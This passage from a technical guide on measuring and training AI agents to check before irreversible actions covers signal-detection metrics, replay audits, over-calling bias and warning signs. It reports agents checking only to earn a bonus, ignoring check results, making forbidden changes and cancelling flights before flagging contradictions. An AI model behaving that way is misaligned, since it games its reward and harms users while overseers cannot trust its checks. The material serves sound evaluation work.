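If hazards are as rare in the test as in real use, average success shows little of the harm. With one hazardous folder in twenty, the three agents would succeed 99.5%, 99.0% and 96.5% of the time, so the agent that loses 70% of needed files would look almost as good as the others. The ratio between check rates on hazardous and safe folders is also misleading, because it is higher for the agent that rarely checks. That agent lists hazardous folders six times as often as safe ones, compared with four times for the agent that follows the cues.

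Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, use two better measures, which come from signal-detection theory:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

For checks, H is the share of hazardous tasks that the agent checks and F is the share of safe ones. The function z converts each share into a distance from the middle of a normal curve. The sensitivity d′ measures how well the agent tells the two kinds of task apart, and the criterion c measures how reluctant it is to check. The agents, in the order of the table, have d′ values of 0, 1.68 and 1.12, and c values of −1.28, 0 and 1.08.

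The agent that rarely checks can therefore read the cues fairly well, and probably needs a lower price on checks or a higher penalty for harm. The agent that checks nearly everything doesn't use the cues, so a higher price might only make it drop checks at random. Dong and colleagues trained four models to imitate copies of themselves that had been nudged towards acting. This changed the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity (d′), whereas training on correct answers raised sensitivity. A price that makes every check less attractive may have the same effect as the nudge, so the designer should monitor whether d′ falls as the price rises.

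Whether an agent should follow the cues or check nearly everything depends on what a check costs. Suppose again that one folder in twenty is hazardous, a right result is worth $5, and a wrong deletion costs $55 (11 times as much) compared with getting it right. Per 100 folders, the agent that follows the cues makes 67 fewer checks than the one that checks nearly everything, but loses on average half a file more, which costs $27.50. Following the cues is therefore better only if a check costs more than about 41 cents. Listing a folder costs about 2 cents, so it is better to list nearly everything. Asking the user a question that takes a minute costs more than 80 cents, so it is better to follow the cues when deciding whether to ask.

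*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent credit for a pair of tasks only if it acts on the one that calls for action and holds back on the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 scored almost the same, at 59.5% and 59.4%, but Gemini handled 90.5% of the tasks that called for action and 65.4% of those that didn't, while Opus handled 76.5% and 79.0%. A designer should report both rates, because a combined score doesn't show which error an agent makes more often.

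### Changing a result and replaying the rest

An agent can list every hazardous folder and ignore what it sees. To find out whether an agent uses the result of a check, the designer restores a recorded attempt to just before the result arrived, deletes or corrupts the result, and lets the agent continue. The agent earns no reward from this audit, unlike from the evidence swap in Proof-of-Use.

Suppose the original listing includes a line showing the template, and the agent leaves the template alone. The designer removes that line and runs the rest of the task ten times, and the agent deletes the template in eight of them. Agents vary from run to run, so the designer also runs the rest of the task ten times with the original listing. If the agent deletes the template in one of those runs, showing the line lowers the deletion rate by 80 − 10 = 70 percentage points.

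Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, use replay to test whether changing one action would have rescued a failed attempt in a shop's simulated back office. Before making the change, their program repeats every recorded action and confirms that each result is identical to the original. They then run five continuations with the change and five without it, and call the unchanged runs a paired placebo. They excluded 40 of 143 candidate attempts whose outcomes were too unstable on replay.

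In an ordinary folder, the agent would delete the old files with or without the listing, so removing the listing proves nothing. In such a folder, the designer instead adds a needed file to the listing.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, audited six models that zoom in on parts of an image to answer questions, replacing every zoomed-in view with a random part of the same image. On one benchmark, DeepEyes's accuracy hardly changed, from 83.3% to 83.8%, so what the tool returned made no difference overall. Mini-o3's accuracy fell from 87.8% to 23.6%, but the disruption itself caused part of the drop. Mini-o3 often detected that the view was wrong and kept calling the tool, and it reached its call limit in 84.8% of attempts. When the researchers made it answer at the limit, its accuracy was still well below normal.

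A large effect shows that an agent relies on its checks, but it doesn't show that the checks help. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) therefore adds a condition in which the tool returns no evidence, and finds that an agent can do worse with persistently misleading results than with no results.

The designer should compare only the next write or the final outcome, because replays soon diverge. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) reports that after researchers removed one action from a web-browsing agent's run, the agent chose the same next action in the rerun as in the original only 28.1% of the time.

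### Repeating the test somewhere new

An agent may have learned to check only folders, so the designer should repeat the paired tasks with other tools and other kinds of harm, such as cancelled bookings or overwritten database records. In Im's experiment, agents without safeguards made forbidden changes in 19.3% of airline episodes and 0.8% of retail ones. Testing only in the retail environment would have missed nearly all of the problem.

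Training can also produce a habit that works only in the original environment. Wang and Xu's model learned a budgeting habit on coloured balls but didn't apply it to numerical problems. When Wang and Xu varied the visible cost of a claim, choices in the abstract game changed, but choices that required code didn't. A designer should therefore change the cost of a check in the new environment and see whether the agent adjusts.

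### Calling too readily and settling too early

Models can be biased toward calling tools even before anyone sets a price. *Diagnosing Intrinsic Over-Calling Bias in LLM Agents* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six small open models on When2Call, a benchmark of single requests that may or may not warrant a tool call. The models called a tool in 92% to 99% of the cases that needed one, but correctly refrained in only 2% to 42% of the cases that didn't.

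To find the cause, the researchers separated the features in each model's internal activity that accompany calling from those that accompany not calling. When the two sets were equally active, Qwen3.5-4B still had an 89% chance of calling. Cancelling this built-in preference for calling in the four Qwen and Ministral models raised accuracy by 4 to 17 points where no call was needed and lowered it by 2 to 5 points where one was. A written instruction to ask for missing details first was much less selective. It raised Ministral-3-8B's accuracy from 42% to 87% where no call was needed, but cut it from 92% to 36% where one was.

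Over-calling in this sense differs from checking too much. In the paper's example, a model receives a Spotify request without a song name or device and calls the tool when it should have asked the user. A higher price on every call would discourage useful lookups as well as this mistake, so the designer should instead count questions to the user separately and set a low price for them.

The opposite error is to stop looking before finding evidence that would change the plan. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, had Llama-3.1-70B answer each of 100 research questions ten times, and compared its internal states at the fourth step across runs. The more similar the states were, the less the runs varied in length, with a correlation of −0.35. But overlap in the text that the runs had retrieved predicted the variation in length better, at −0.63, and the similarity of internal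 states added no significant predictive power after accounting for that overlap.

By Mehta and Datta's measure, the model looked as settled on questions it consistently got wrong as on those it got right. Telling the model to commit to a strategy made its runs 28% less variable than adding filler text of the same length, but didn't make it more accurate. They conclude that the measure detects stability but can't show that an agent settled too soon. A designer can test whether an agent settled too soon by replaying an attempt with new evidence that should change its course.

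### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely problem | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| Call counts near zero | Call collapse | Go back to an earlier checkpoint, make reads free and add recorded attempts that use tools |
| Checks clustered after the write | The reward counts checks that come too late | Credit only checks made before a write that can't be undone, and keep the full penalty for harm |
| The same check on every task | The agent ignores cues or is satisfying a rule | Replay with altered results, and train on pairs with cues if the check is expensive |
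| Checks that vanish when unrewarded | The agent checks to earn a bonus | Replace the bonus with planted hazards and a penalty for harm |

The number of checks on hazardous tasks is the count that matters, because a low total number of tool calls isn't always a failure. For example, AdaTIR's model almost stopped using its calculator on grade-school problems and became slightly more accurate.

Checking after a write is also normal when the agent can undo it, as when it runs tests after editing code. But checking afterwards comes too late in cases like one in AgentAbstain, where seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Moving the check earlier may not be enough, because when the problem became visible only during the task, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen the problem in a tool result.

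To find out whether checks depend on a bonus, the designer can continue training a copy of the agent without the bonus and count its checks on the hazardous tasks. The copy's reward should still include the penalty for harm. If the copy stops checking despite the penalty, either the agent never used the results of its checks or the hazards are too rare in training for the penalty to keep it checking. Replaying attempts from before the bonus was removed can show which explanation is right.
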